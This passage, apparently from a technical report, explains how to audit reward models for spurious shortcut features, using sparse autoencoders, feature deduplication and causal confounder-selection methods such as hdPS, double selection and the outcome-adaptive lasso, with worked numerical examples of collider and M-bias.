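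Movva and colleagues compared their list with one from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), in which a language model proposes principles from labelled pairs, and the principles are then clustered, tested and filtered. Each method supplied ten features for each of five datasets. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted human choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were broader and missed LMArena users' preference for Markdown and for unsafe answers. But in a regression that included both lists, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant. Since each list contained information that the other lacked, an auditor who has the resources to run both methods should combine them.

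### Reward models built on sparse features

An autoencoder trained on embeddings finds features of the preference data. To find the features a particular reward model uses, researchers can train an autoencoder on that model's internal activations. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to do this for a 7-billion-parameter model and find the features that most raised or lowered its reward.

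Another option is to build a new reward model from sparse features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle of a Llama model. They discarded the later layers and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

The SARM reward model multiplies each feature's activation, z, by a weight, w, learned from preference data. A feature that GPT-4o described as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877, so an activation of 100 would lower the reward by about 0.09.

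The design need not reduce accuracy. A SARM with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the SARM's trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

The weights in SARM are exact, but the feature names are guesses. GPT-4o named one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", although one of its three example texts is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature partly detects such closing lines, SARM rewards a shortcut that an auditor who read only the names would miss.

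*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects features before training the reward model. It counts how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses, and keeps the 128 with the largest difference in each direction. A feature active in 30% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones would have a difference of 0.2. A small neural network then computes the score from the selected features. The method trains less than 1% of the usual number of parameters, but it can select a feature that is more common in preferred responses without being the reason they were preferred. The network can also combine features in complicated ways, so, unlike in SARM, no single weight gives a feature's effect.

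### Removing duplicates

All these sources produce near-duplicates. The 14 biases validated for Qwen3-8B include "educational value bias" and "educational bias", both defined as a preference for educational, detailed answers, even though the teacher had instructions to merge similar entries. "Elaboration bias" and "explanation bias" are also similar. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of autoencoder features from 32 to 128, the share that were both well described and distinct fell from 39.3% to 29.2%, and predictions of human choices did not improve.

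One remedy is to compare meanings by converting each description into an embedding and grouping those that are close together. This groups "uses bullet points" with "contains a bulleted list", but it may also merge bulleted lists with numbered ones, which a reward model could treat differently. It can even merge opposites, such as a preference for longer answers and a preference for shorter ones. Lai and colleagues include both in their definition of length bias, but an auditor needs to know which one the model has.

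Another is to compare the texts in which the features occur, using the Jaccard similarity:

J = texts with both features / texts with at least one of them

Suppose one feature occurs in 400 texts, another in 420, and both in 380. Then 440 texts have at least one, and J is 380/440, or 0.86. Features with different meanings can also have a high J. For example, if one language model opens with "Certainly!" and closes with an offer of help, the two phrases will occur in nearly the same texts, but the reward model may respond to only one.

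Ravuru and Srivastava merge candidates at this stage only if they have similar descriptions and occur in many of the same texts. Features that overlap but differ in meaning are best kept separate until someone can change one without changing the other.

Duplicates left on the list interfere with later statistics. For example, adjusting for "elaboration" while testing "explanation" removes most of the effect under study. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, including both in a linear regression makes the standard error of each estimate about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so a real effect can look like noise. Each duplicate also adds a test, and procedures that guard against chance findings usually become stricter as tests are added.

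Duplicates can also make a list of findings look more reliable than it is. Suppose an audit reports ten shortcuts, of which five are versions of one real preference and five are false. Merging the duplicates leaves one true finding and five false ones, which raises the error rate from 50% to 83%.

### Deciding which texts have a feature

Before testing a candidate, the auditor has to record which texts contain it. A short program can do this for features with a precise form, such as lines that begin with a bullet. The program gives the same answer every time and needs almost no compute, even to check 500 features in 5,000 texts. A language model would have to make 2.5 million judgements to do the same. Ravuru and Srivastava express every candidate as a rule that a program can check.

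Rules work poorly for features like flattery or a hedging tone. A rule that looks for "perhaps" and "might" misses other ways of hedging and wrongly counts "the might of the empire". A language model can judge tone directly, though it also makes mistakes.

These mistakes usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose flattery raises the reward by 1 point and occurs in 200 of 1,000 answers. A judge that flags 80% of the flattering answers and 10% of the others will flag 160 flattering answers and 80 others. About 67% of the flagged answers are then flattering, compared with 5% of the rest. If nothing else affects the reward, the flagged answers score on average 0.61 points higher than the rest, instead of 1 point higher.

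Judging errors shrink the gap much more when a feature is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are flattering, the same judge flags 16 of them along with 98 ordinary answers, and the gap shrinks to 0.14. A screen could easily discard a feature whose true effect is seven times the measured one.

Labeling mistakes can also create a spurious effect. If the judge tends to label good answers "confident" whatever their tone, confidence will appear to raise the reward. Hiding the scores from the judge helps, but answer quality can still influence its labels. The auditor can check a sample by hand, including texts that the judge did not flag.

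The descriptions given to autoencoder features are another source of error. In Movva and colleagues' study, the average correlation between a feature's values and a language model's judgments of whether texts fit its description was 0.33. At that correlation, the description accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the feature, so testing the description on new texts is quite different from testing the feature itself.

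### What a list cannot reveal

A screen can only test features that are on the list and vary in the sample. If every answer is polite, there are no impolite answers to compare them with. In preference data, the feature has to differ between the two responses in at least some pairs. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the choices cannot show which values the annotators prefer.

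How developers generate the responses determines much of this variation. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in topic and content. Searching only one of the datasets would miss preferences that the other could reveal.

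Some shortcuts appear only in particular contexts. *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces a list of 52 reward-model biases from an auditing game, in which auditors try to discover what other researchers have trained into a model. One bias raises the score of Spanish responses that contain a colour word, and another lowers the score of Kotlin code that uses nullable types. Movva and colleagues removed all non-English prompts, so their search could not have found the Spanish bias. Including a few Spanish responses would hardly help, because averaging over all languages would hide the effect, as averaging over a broad mix of prompts hid the effect of lists on how-to questions.

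More data helps an audit find features that are merely rare. When Lai and colleagues ran one round of their search on a quarter of a dataset of about 9,000 pairs, they found 12 biases in the judge Mistral-7B, compared with 27 on the full dataset. An audit that finds no effect for a candidate feature should also report how many texts contained it, because finding no effect in three texts is much weaker evidence than finding none in 2,000.

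Auditors can also generate examples that vary in ways their existing data doesn't. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model to steer text generation towards responses that it scores wrongly, without needing a list of suspected features. This can produce failures that no existing sample contains, but someone still has to work out what those failures have in common.

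## Ranking candidates with confounder-selection algorithms

After marking which texts contain each candidate feature, an auditor can compare the scores of texts with and without it. A confounder may cause the difference in scores, so the auditor also has to choose which other features to hold fixed, and must do so separately for each of, say, 500 candidates. Epidemiologists and economists have developed rules for making this choice from causal knowledge and algorithms for making it from data. The tests described below all use health data, economic data, or simulations, so any conclusions about reward models are inferences.

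### Rules that use causal knowledge

A *back-door path* links treatment and outcome through an arrow that points into the treatment, as in list ← how-to question → reward. Under the *back-door criterion*, researchers adjust for pre-treatment covariates that block every such path. To apply it they need a complete diagram of how all the covariates affect one another, which Guo and colleagues note is rarely available. Four other rules need less:

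| Rule | Covariates to adjust for | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pre-treatment | Everything measured before the treatment | The full set of measured covariates is sufficient | One of them is a collider |
| Common cause | Causes of both treatment and outcome | The data include every relevant pre-treatment covariate | A common cause is missing, and the rule passes over a covariate that would have blocked its path |
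| Disjunctive cause | Causes of the treatment, the outcome or both | At least one subset of the measured covariates is sufficient | No such subset exists |
| Modified disjunctive cause | The same, minus known instruments, plus proxies for unmeasured common causes | Researchers can recognise the instruments and the proxies | A poor proxy leaves the bias in place or adds to it |

Supporters of the all-pre-treatment rule argue that an observational study should imitate a randomised experiment, which balances every pre-treatment covariate. The disjunctive rule works under the weaker assumption that some subset of the measured covariates is sufficient. The set that the rule selects is then sufficient too, provided that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

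*Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) proposed the modified version, which leaves out instruments because adjusting for one can magnify any remaining confounding. VanderWeele concedes that researchers seldom know enough to be sure a variable is an instrument. The modified version also limits proxies to those for a common cause of treatment and outcome, since other proxies may be colliders.

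The disjunctive rules are circular when applied to a shortcut search. They require the auditor to know whether each covariate affects the reward, but most of the covariates are themselves candidate features, whose effect on the reward the search is meant to determine. The auditor can judge this more confidently for variables that precede the response, such as the type of question, the language of the prompt and the language model that wrote the answer. The language model is a particularly likely confounder, because one model may favour lists and also give better answers. If nobody recorded which model wrote each answer, a stock opening such as "Certainly!" could serve as a proxy for this confounder.

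### Why it is not enough to keep covariates tied to both

Many researchers apply the common cause rule by running tests, keeping only covariates that are associated with both the treatment and the outcome. Guo and colleagues give an example in which this procedure selects nothing and leaves the confounding untouched. With text in place of their abstract variables, the diagram could be:

list ← forum → difficulty → reward

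Suppose half the questions in a dataset come from a help forum and half from a debate forum. On the help forum, 80% of answers use lists and 90% of questions are easy. On the debate forum, the figures are 20% and 10%. Answers to easy questions get a reward of 3 and answers to hard ones get 1, whatever their layout. Easy questions then account for 74% of the answers with lists and 26% of the prose answers, so answers with lists score 0.96 points higher on average, even though lists have no effect on the reward.

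Within each forum, a question's difficulty does not predict whether the answer uses a list. Among answers with the same layout and difficulty, the forum does not predict the reward. Each covariate therefore fails one of the two tests when the other is held fixed, and the procedure drops both, even though adjusting for either one alone would have removed the whole gap.

Someone who knew the diagram would have kept the forum, because it causes both lists and reward. If the forum were missing from the data, the common cause rule would fail even for someone who knew the diagram, because it would drop difficulty, which does not cause lists. The disjunctive rule would keep difficulty, which is enough to control for the confounding.

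Running the tests one after the other also works. The researcher first drops covariates that add nothing to predicting the treatment, which leaves the forum. Once difficulty has been dropped, the forum does predict the reward, so it stays. Guo and colleagues warn that any such procedure assumes that the initial covariates are sufficient, and that tests with little statistical power will keep too few of them. They think the common cause idea is useful earlier, when researchers are deciding what to measure. An auditor could likewise use it to decide what to record about each prompt.

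### The high-dimensional propensity score

Health databases contain thousands of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, too many to assess one by one. The *high-dimensional propensity score* (hdPS) is a widely used algorithm for choosing among them. A propensity score is the probability that a case receives the treatment, given its covariates, and researchers can use it to reweight the data.

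In the earlier example of 200 answers, 80% of answers to how-to questions were lists, so their propensity score is 0.8. Each of those lists gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each prose answer gets 1/0.2 = 5. When answers to opinion questions are weighted the same way, lists and prose both average 2, and the false gap of 1.2 points disappears.

Tazare, Wyss and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency of high‐dimensional propensity score analyses*, set out five steps:

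1. Divide the data by type, such as diagnoses, referrals and prescriptions. The equivalent for an audit might be words in the prompt, topics and details of where the prompt came from.
2. Within each type, keep the most common features recorded before the treatment, often the top 200.
3. Turn each feature into three yes-or-no covariates, which record whether it occurs at least once, at least as often as the median, and at least as often as the 75th percentile.
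4. Rank the covariates by how much bias each could cause, usually with the Bross formula.
5. Add the top 200 to 500 to the covariates that the researchers chose themselves, estimate the propensity score, and match or weight the cases.

The Bross formula is

score = [P₁(RR − 1) + 1] / [P₀(RR − 1) + 1]

P₁ is the share of treated cases that have the covariate, and P₀ is the share of untreated cases that have it. RR is the risk ratio, the chance of the outcome with the covariate divided by the chance without it. The score estimates the factor by which leaving out the covariate would multiply the treatment's risk ratio, so a score of 1 means no distortion. The ranking uses the absolute value of the score's logarithm because scores of 1.33 and 0.75 are equally serious: they distort the risk ratio by the same factor in opposite directions.

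A risk ratio needs a yes-or-no outcome, so suppose that a developer accepts an answer if its reward exceeds some threshold. The treatment is a bulleted list. Of the answers with lists, 60% are long, compared with 20% of the prose answers, and long answers are twice as likely as short ones to pass the threshold. The score for length is

[0.6 × (2 − 1) + 1] / [0.2 × (2 − 1) + 1] = 1.6 / 1.2 = 1.33

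Even if lists had no effect at all, they would pass 1.33 times as often as prose.

Now take an instrument, such as the hidden instruction to use bullets described earlier. It accompanied 90% of the answers with lists and 10% of the others. Half of all answers have lists, and lists double the chance of acceptance from 0.2 to 0.4. The instruction affects acceptance only through the list, but it still has a risk ratio above 1:

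- with the instruction, the chance of acceptance is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38
- without it, the chance is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22

The risk ratio is 0.38/0.22 = 1.73, and the score is

[0.9 × 0.73 + 1] / [0.1 × 0.73 + 1] = 1.54

The instrument outranks length, although only length is a confounder.

Tazare and colleagues write that the Bross formula gives instruments less weight but can still select them. In this example, the reduction depends on how strongly lists affect acceptance. If lists had no effect, the instruction's risk ratio and score would both be 1. The instruction ranks above length once lists raise the chance of acceptance by more than about 57%. The formula is therefore least effective at excluding instruments when the treatment is a strong shortcut.

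One remedy is to calculate the covariate's risk ratio separately for lists and for prose. The hidden instruction's ratio would be 1 in both groups, as long as there is no unmeasured confounder. Tazare and colleagues also describe cut-offs for removing likely instruments, one of which removes covariates whose risk ratio is above about 4.5 for the treatment and below about 1.65 for the outcome. The hidden instruction has ratios of 9 and 1.73, so it would narrowly avoid removal.

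One of VanderWeele's objections to hdPS is that it assesses covariates one at a time, so the selected covariates may not be sufficient even if the initial set is. This problem is worse for text, because ten features that nearly duplicate length would each score about 1.33 and could push a different confounder off the list.

The method can nevertheless work well. Tazare and colleagues used it to study whether proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, raise the risk of a heart attack in people taking the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. They expected no effect, which corresponds to a hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' rates of heart attack) of 1. The unadjusted ratio was 1.23, and adjusting for ten covariates chosen by hand lowered it only to 1.17. Adding the 500 top-ranked covariates lowered it to 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.28. Removing four to nine suspected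 instruments raised it to 1.06 and narrowed the interval slightly.

### Double selection

*Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2012) addresses a different weakness, which VanderWeele considers perhaps the most important one in hdPS. Researchers often select covariates by checking which ones predict the outcome, then calculate a confidence interval as if they had chosen the covariates in advance. Such an interval can be badly wrong even with only one covariate to consider, a case worked through in the *Supplementary Appendix* (2013).

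An example with made-up numbers shows why. List use, length and reward are each scaled to a standard deviation of about 1. List use and length correlate at 0.8, lists have no effect on the reward, and length has a small effect of 0.1. In a regression on 1,000 answers that includes both, the coefficient for length has a standard error of about 0.05, so length fails a test at the 5% level and is dropped about half the time. The coefficient for lists then includes most of the effect of length, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, with a standard error of only 0.03. In roughly 70% of the samples where length has been dropped, a second test would wrongly find a significant effect of lists.

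The outcome regression drops length because its effect on the reward is small. But length strongly predicts list use, and a regression with list use as the outcome would almost never drop it. Double selection therefore looks for covariates in both places:

1. Predict the treatment from all the covariates with a lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Keep the covariates with non-zero coefficients.
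2. Predict the outcome from all the covariates with another lasso, leaving the treatment out. Keep the covariates with non-zero coefficients here too.
3. Run an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment and every covariate kept in either step. The coefficient on the treatment is the estimated effect.

Researchers can add covariates they consider important, as long as these don't greatly outnumber the selected ones. With large samples, the confidence interval is valid even if the lassos miss some relevant covariates, because a covariate that both miss is too weakly related to treatment and outcome to affect the interval much.

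The guarantee depends on *sparsity*, meaning that a small number of covariates, s, is enough to remove nearly all the confounding. The theory requires s² × (log p)² / n to shrink towards zero as the sample grows, where n is the number of cases and p is the larger of n and the number of covariates. With 5,000 answers and 500 covariates, this quantity is about 0.36 if five covariates are enough and about 5.8 if 20 are needed. The theory sets no cut-off for a particular sample, but the second figure is a reason for caution because a reward model may well respond to dozens of features.

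Belloni and colleagues applied double selection to a well-known study that linked legal abortion to lower crime. The original researchers had used eight control variables. Double selection selected eight to 14, depending on the type of crime, and the estimates became too imprecise to support a conclusion. The most important addition was the initial abortion rate, which may be a proxy for other lasting differences between states.

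Guo and colleagues describe double selection as a statistical version of the disjunctive rule, since it keeps covariates related to either the treatment or the outcome. It shares the rule's weakness of keeping instruments. A hidden instruction that strongly predicts lists would pass the first step even if it had no other connection to the reward.

### The outcome-adaptive lasso

Shortreed and Ertefaie designed the outcome-adaptive lasso to keep instruments out. Choi and Brookhart (2025), in *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting*, explain how it works:

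1. Fit a regression of the outcome on the treatment and all the covariates. Call the coefficient of covariate j in this regression α_j.
2. Give each covariate a penalty weight w_j = |α_j|^(−γ), where γ is greater than 1. Covariates that barely predict the outcome get a heavy penalty.
3. Fit a propensity score model by lasso, with the total penalty λ × Σ w_j|β_j|, where β_j is the covariate's coefficient for predicting the treatment.
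4. Repeat step 3 for several values of λ. Choose the value whose propensity weights best balance the covariates between treated and untreated cases, counting each imbalance in proportion to |α_j|.

In Shortreed and Ertefaie's settings, γ is always at least about 5. At that value, a covariate whose coefficient is a tenth of another's gets a penalty 100,000 times as heavy. The hidden instruction has no effect on the reward once the regression includes list use, so its coefficient would be close to zero and the lasso would almost certainly drop it.

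The method aims to keep both confounders and covariates that predict only the outcome, because the latter make the estimate more precise. Simulations in *G-computation, propensity score-based methods, and targeted maximum likelihood estimator for causal inference* (2020) support this aim, since adjusting for all causes of the outcome improved the estimates. The simulations covered only settings where the models were correct and the treated and untreated groups overlapped.

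However, the outcome-adaptive lasso may also drop a weak confounder. In the example with 1,000 answers, length strongly predicted lists but had only a small effect on the reward, so in a modest sample it could look like an instrument. Double selection would keep both length and a true instrument, while the outcome-adaptive lasso might drop both. Loh and Vansteelandt (2020), in *Confounder selection strategies targeting stable treatment effect estimators*, make the related criticism that penalising covariates that predict only the treatment can invalidate the resulting tests and confidence intervals.

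The original method is for yes-or-no treatments, but many text features, such as length or the number of exclamation marks, vary in amount. *A doubly robust estimator for continuous treatments in high dimensions* (2025) extends the method to such features by replacing the outcome coefficients in step 2 with a measure of association that also detects curved relationships. *Variable selection-combined causal mediation analysis for continuous treatments* (2026) uses another extension to estimate how much of an effect passes through a mediator, and it would be natural to ask this about lists and length.

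### How the methods compare

Choi and Brookhart tested the outcome-adaptive lasso against two alternatives. One was Loh and Vansteelandt's method, which orders covariates by the smaller of their p-values for association with the treatment and with the outcome. It adds them in that order and selects the smallest set at which the estimated effect stabilizes. The other, stable balancing weighting, finds the weights that vary as little as possible while making the treated and untreated groups similar on every covariate. It doesn't select covariates or model the treatment.

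The table shows results for simulated data with 500 cases and 20 covariates. Two covariates were confounders, two predicted only the outcome, two were strong instruments and the rest were noise. Each figure is a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true effect) divided by that of a model that used only the confounders and outcome predictors.

| Method | Unrelated covariates | Correlated covariates |
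|---|---|---|
| Adjust for everything | 2.98 | 4.80 |
| Outcome-adaptive lasso | 1.81 | 2.41 |
| Loh and Vansteelandt's method | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| Stable balancing weighting | 1.45 | 0.84 |

Text features tend to be correlated, so the second column is probably the better guide for an audit. In that column, the outcome-adaptive lasso had half the error of adjusting for everything, but balancing had a far lower error still. Loh and Vansteelandt's method also had a fairly low error, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

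Karim and Lei (2025), in *Is there a competitive advantage to using multivariate statistical or machine learning*, compared the Bross ranking with newer selection methods. They took real survey data on obesity and simulated which participants had diabetes, with the true effect of obesity set to zero. Of 142 covariates derived from prescriptions, 94 contributed to the simulated outcome and 48 were noise. Across 500 simulated datasets, the top 100 covariates in the Bross ranking gave an average error of −0.0001 in the estimated difference in risk, and using all 142 did about as well, at 0.0002. XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, had a larger average error of 0.0074, although its estimates varied less.

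When only 5% of participants were obese, XGBoost's average error rose to 0.0259, compared with 0.0035 for the Bross ranking. Many candidate features in text are at least that rare, which is a reason not to rely on XGBoost to select covariates in an audit.

Karim and Lei also ran the methods on the real diabetes data and found that they often selected different covariates. Of the 60 covariates that a lasso chose, 47 (78%) were in the Bross top 100. But the top 100 made up 70% of all the covariates, so a random selection would have overlapped almost as much. Despite the different selections, the estimated odds ratios for obesity all fell between about 1.50 and 1.56. Different sets of correlated covariates can remove much the same confounding, so an algorithm's selection of a particular covariate is weak evidence that the covariate matters.

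VanderWeele had hoped that more flexible methods would help, especially targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which uses machine learning to model both the treatment and the outcome. *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators* (Karim and Lei, 2025) tested this on similar simulated data. TMLE's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95.7% of the time with logistic regression as the only learner, around 92% with three learners, and 71.4% when XGBoost was added as a fourth. Simpler propensity score methods that used the prescription covariates reached about 97%. Leaving out those covariates was much worse than any choice of algorithm, reducing coverage to about 6%.

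### Screening thousands of features from text

The closest precedent for an audit is *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment* (Wyss, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They compared drug treatments in three groups of US patients and extracted covariates from doctors' free-text notes. The simplest method recorded which single words and word pairs occurred in a patient's notes. Others picked out medical terms or grouped words and sentences by their embeddings. The largest set had 35,634 candidate covariates for 26,056 patients, and a lasso kept 806 of the covariates.

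The team removed any covariate that occurred in fewer than 1% of patients, then ranked the rest by correlation with the treatment. They read through the top of the list and removed covariates that did not seem to be risk factors for the outcome. This manual review removed the most dangerous instruments but required medical knowledge.

In the first group, patients took either a high or a low dose of a proton pump inhibitor, and the outcome was gastrointestinal bleeding. Earlier trials suggested that the dose makes no difference, so the hazard ratio should have been close to 1. The unadjusted ratio was 2.77. Adjusting for 84 covariates chosen by researchers lowered it to 1.80, and adding insurance codes lowered it to 1.40. Adding tens of thousands of words and word pairs lowered it only to 1.38. The text also made little difference in the other two groups, and more sophisticated language tools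 did no better than counting words.

The extra covariates also reduced the overlap between treated and untreated patients because they predicted the treatment so well. The standard weights, like those in the example of 200 answers, then failed to balance many covariates. The researchers switched to weights that reduce the influence of patients who were almost certain to receive one treatment. These weights balanced the groups better but changed the population to which the estimate applies.

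The overlap problem would be worse in an audit, since line breaks and short paragraphs can predict a bulleted list almost perfectly. In a sample of 5,000 answers, the 1% filter would also drop any feature found in fewer than 50, probably including triple spaces and "goblin".

### What this offers a shortcut search

The most direct use of these algorithms is to choose covariates when testing one candidate. Double selection suits this task because it guards against dropping a weak confounder and provides a confidence interval. It needs two lasso fits per candidate, all of which can use scores the auditor already has.

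The auditor still has to decide which variables to give the lassos, since statistical tests can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator. VanderWeele gives the example of body mass index in a study of exercise and heart disease. Being overweight can be a result of too little exercise or a reason for it, so he suggests using a measurement taken before the exercise. The auditor can't do this for a response's length or tone, because neither has an earlier measurement.

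An auditor can reasonably run the analysis twice, first adjusting only for covariates that precede the response and then also for the other response features. If the estimated effect of lists falls from 0.5 points to 0.1 when length is included, either length confounds the comparison or lists raise the reward by making answers longer. The auditor can then test whether lists affect the reward apart from length by adding a list to an answer while keeping its length the same.

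The algorithms can also help decide which candidates to test by editing. For this purpose, it is better to treat each candidate as the treatment in turn and rank the candidates by their adjusted effects than to rank them by Bross score, which measures how much a covariate would distort the estimate for some other feature. A word that makes acceptance five times as likely gets a Bross score of exactly 1 if it is equally common in lists and prose. The Bross ranking becomes useful once a candidate has reached the editing stage, because it shows which other features most need to stay the same in the edited text. Ranking requires no significance threshold, but an auditor who reports the top candidates as findings has to account for the number of tests.

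None of these methods can prove that a reward model uses a feature. Double selection assumes that the variation the covariates leave unexplained is unrelated to the treatment. Much of that variation might be luck in a drug study, but in a reward model's score it comes from properties of the text that the regression has missed, such as how well an answer is argued. Some of these properties probably correlate with the use of lists, which would bias the estimate. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

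The adjusted ranking can also miss shortcuts, and an auditor can check how often by testing a few low-ranked candidates. For example, an auditor with 50 editing tests could use 40 on the top-ranked candidates and ten on candidates drawn at random from the other 460. If three of those ten changed the score, the ranking would be missing many shortcuts.

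## Keeping out colliders, instruments and other harmful controls

Adjusting for more covariates can make an estimate less accurate. Adjusting for some covariates creates a gap in reward that the feature did not cause, and adjusting for others enlarges an existing bias. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect the auditor wants to measure. The auditor's choice of texts can bias the estimate in similar ways, even if no covariates are added.

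### Auditing only the responses that won

Suppose half the responses in a dataset have some feature, half are good, and the two are unrelated. Annotators like both, and the probability that they choose a response is

P(chosen) = 0.1 + 0.4F + 0.4Q

where F is 1 if the response has the feature and Q is 1 if it is good. Among 1,000 responses, each combination of F and Q occurs 250 times. The annotators choose these numbers:

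| | Good responses chosen | Poor responses chosen | Share of chosen responses that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 225 | 125 | 64% |
| Without the feature | 125 | 25 | 83% |

Now take a reward model that gives good responses 1 point, gives poor ones 0 and ignores the feature. An auditor who scores only the 500 chosen responses will find an average of 0.64 with the feature and 0.83 without it, and may conclude that the model penalises the feature. In fact, responses without the feature rarely won unless they were good, while those with it could win on less merit. Being chosen is a collider:

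feature → chosen ← quality → reward

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive the exact size of this bias. Write p₁₁ for the probability of choosing a response with the feature and good quality, p₁₀ for one with the feature and poor quality, and so on. The false gap has the same sign as

p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁

which here is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.16. To get the gap itself, multiply by the share of good responses and the share of poor ones (0.5 × 0.5), then divide by the selection rates with and without the feature (0.7 and 0.3). The result is −0.19, the difference between 64% and 83%.

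The sign of the bias depends on how annotators choose. If they dislike the feature, so that the probability is 0.5 − 0.4F + 0.4Q, the two percentages swap. Chosen responses with the feature are then better on average than those without it, and the model appears to reward a feature that doesn't affect its score. Looking only at chosen responses introduces no bias if the feature and quality each multiply the probability by a constant, for example if it is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with only one and 0.9 with both.

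Filters on pairs can have a similar effect. *BiasReducer* builds one of its benchmarks from people's comparisons of chatbot answers and keeps only pairs with a decisive preference. Suppose one response in each pair has a list and is the better response half the time. People might reach a decisive preference in 90% of pairs where the better response has the list, but in only 50% of pairs where the worse one does. The response with the list would then be the better one in 64% of the decisive pairs, so a reward model that scored only quality would favour it in 64% of them. The filter doesn't spoil the benchmark's test of whether reward models agree with people when style and preference conflict, but pairs filtered this way would be a poor basis for estimating the effect of a list.

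Keeping only high-scoring responses causes a different problem, because it distorts the measured size of a feature's effect. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 without the feature and 1 with it. Among responses that score above 1, the difference in average score is only 0.27. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) point out in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that selecting on the outcome alone creates no association if the treatment has no effect. So if the auditor selects by the audited model's own score, and nothing else confounds the comparison, a difference among the high scorers is still evidence of an effect, though a poor measure of its size.

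The simplest remedy is to score the rejected responses as well. Across all 1,000 responses in the example, half of those with the feature are good, as are half of those without it, so the false gap disappears. The auditor should not then add the human label to the regression as a stand-in for quality, because holding the label fixed would bring back the whole bias. Among the rejected responses, 17% of those with the feature are good, compared with 36% of those without it, which is another gap of 19 points.

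If the rejected responses no longer exist, the auditor can weight each remaining response by 1 divided by its probability of selection. The 25 poor responses without the feature would each count ten times, and the 225 good ones with it would each count about 1.1 times, which restores the original 250 of each. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (Gkatzionis and Burgess, 2018) tested this approach in simulations of genetic studies. Weighting reduced the bias when the model of selection was correct, but made it worse when the model was wrong and the bias was moderate. An auditor who doesn't know how annotators weighed quality could easily worsen the bias in this way.

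To gauge when selection is a serious problem, they also simulated a risk factor with no effect on the disease and tested for an effect at the 5% level. When one standard deviation of the risk factor multiplied the odds of selection by 1.65, 6.6% of the tests were false positives. This rose to about 24% with a multiplier of 2.72 and about 78% with a multiplier of 7.39. The corresponding multiplier for the feature in the example of 1,000 responses is 3. Real annotators are usually less one-sided about a single feature. Lists won 65.5% of pairs in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, or odds of 1.9 to 1, so the bias from auditing winners will often be smaller than in the example. However, larger samples make false positives more likely because they make even a small bias statistically significant.

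### Colliders that come before the response

The length of a prompt is fixed before anyone writes the response, so it cannot be a mediator, and the all-pre-treatment rule would adjust for it. It can still be a collider. Suppose that questions with many parts produce longer prompts and invite lists. Prompts with more background detail are also longer, and they get better answers:

list ← number of parts → prompt length ← background detail → reward

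In this example, the number of parts in a prompt and its amount of background detail are unrelated and unrecorded, and lists have no effect on the reward. Comparing answers that use lists with answers in prose correctly shows no difference in reward. But among prompts of the same length, those with more parts tend to have less background detail, so answers with lists appear to get lower rewards when the auditor holds prompt length fixed. Researchers call this M-bias because the causal diagram forms an M when the two hidden causes are drawn at the top.

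To calculate the size of the bias, treat list use as a matter of degree and scale every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the effect of the number of parts on list use and b its effect on prompt length. Let c be the effect of background detail on prompt length and d its effect on the reward. If all the effects are linear, the correlations are:

- list use and prompt length: ab
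- prompt length and reward: cd
- list use and reward: 0

In a regression of the reward on list use and prompt length, the coefficient for list use is

[r(list, reward) − r(list, length) × r(length, reward)] / [1 − r(list, length)²]

where r is a correlation and "length" means prompt length. Substituting the three values gives

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

The true effect is zero, so the whole coefficient is bias. With all four effects at 0.6, it is −0.1296/0.8704, or about −0.15. With all four at 0.3, it is only about −0.008. In an audit of 5,000 texts, the standard error of such a coefficient is roughly 0.014. The smaller bias would be too small to detect, but the larger one would be more than ten standard errors from zero and would look like strong evidence of an effect.

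Researchers have long disagreed about whether M-bias should change how they choose covariates. The statistician Donald Rubin defended adjusting for every pre-treatment covariate, and Guo and colleagues quote him as saying he could not think of a credible real-life situation in which he would do otherwise. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, replied with an example from Rubin's own work on smoking and lung cancer. Seat-belt use comes before the outcome and doesn't cause cancer, but it may reflect both a person's attitude to social norms, which affects smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which affects the risk of cancer. Adjusting for it could therefore create a false association between smoking and cancer. Rubin compared such structures to a cone balanced on its point and considered them very rare.

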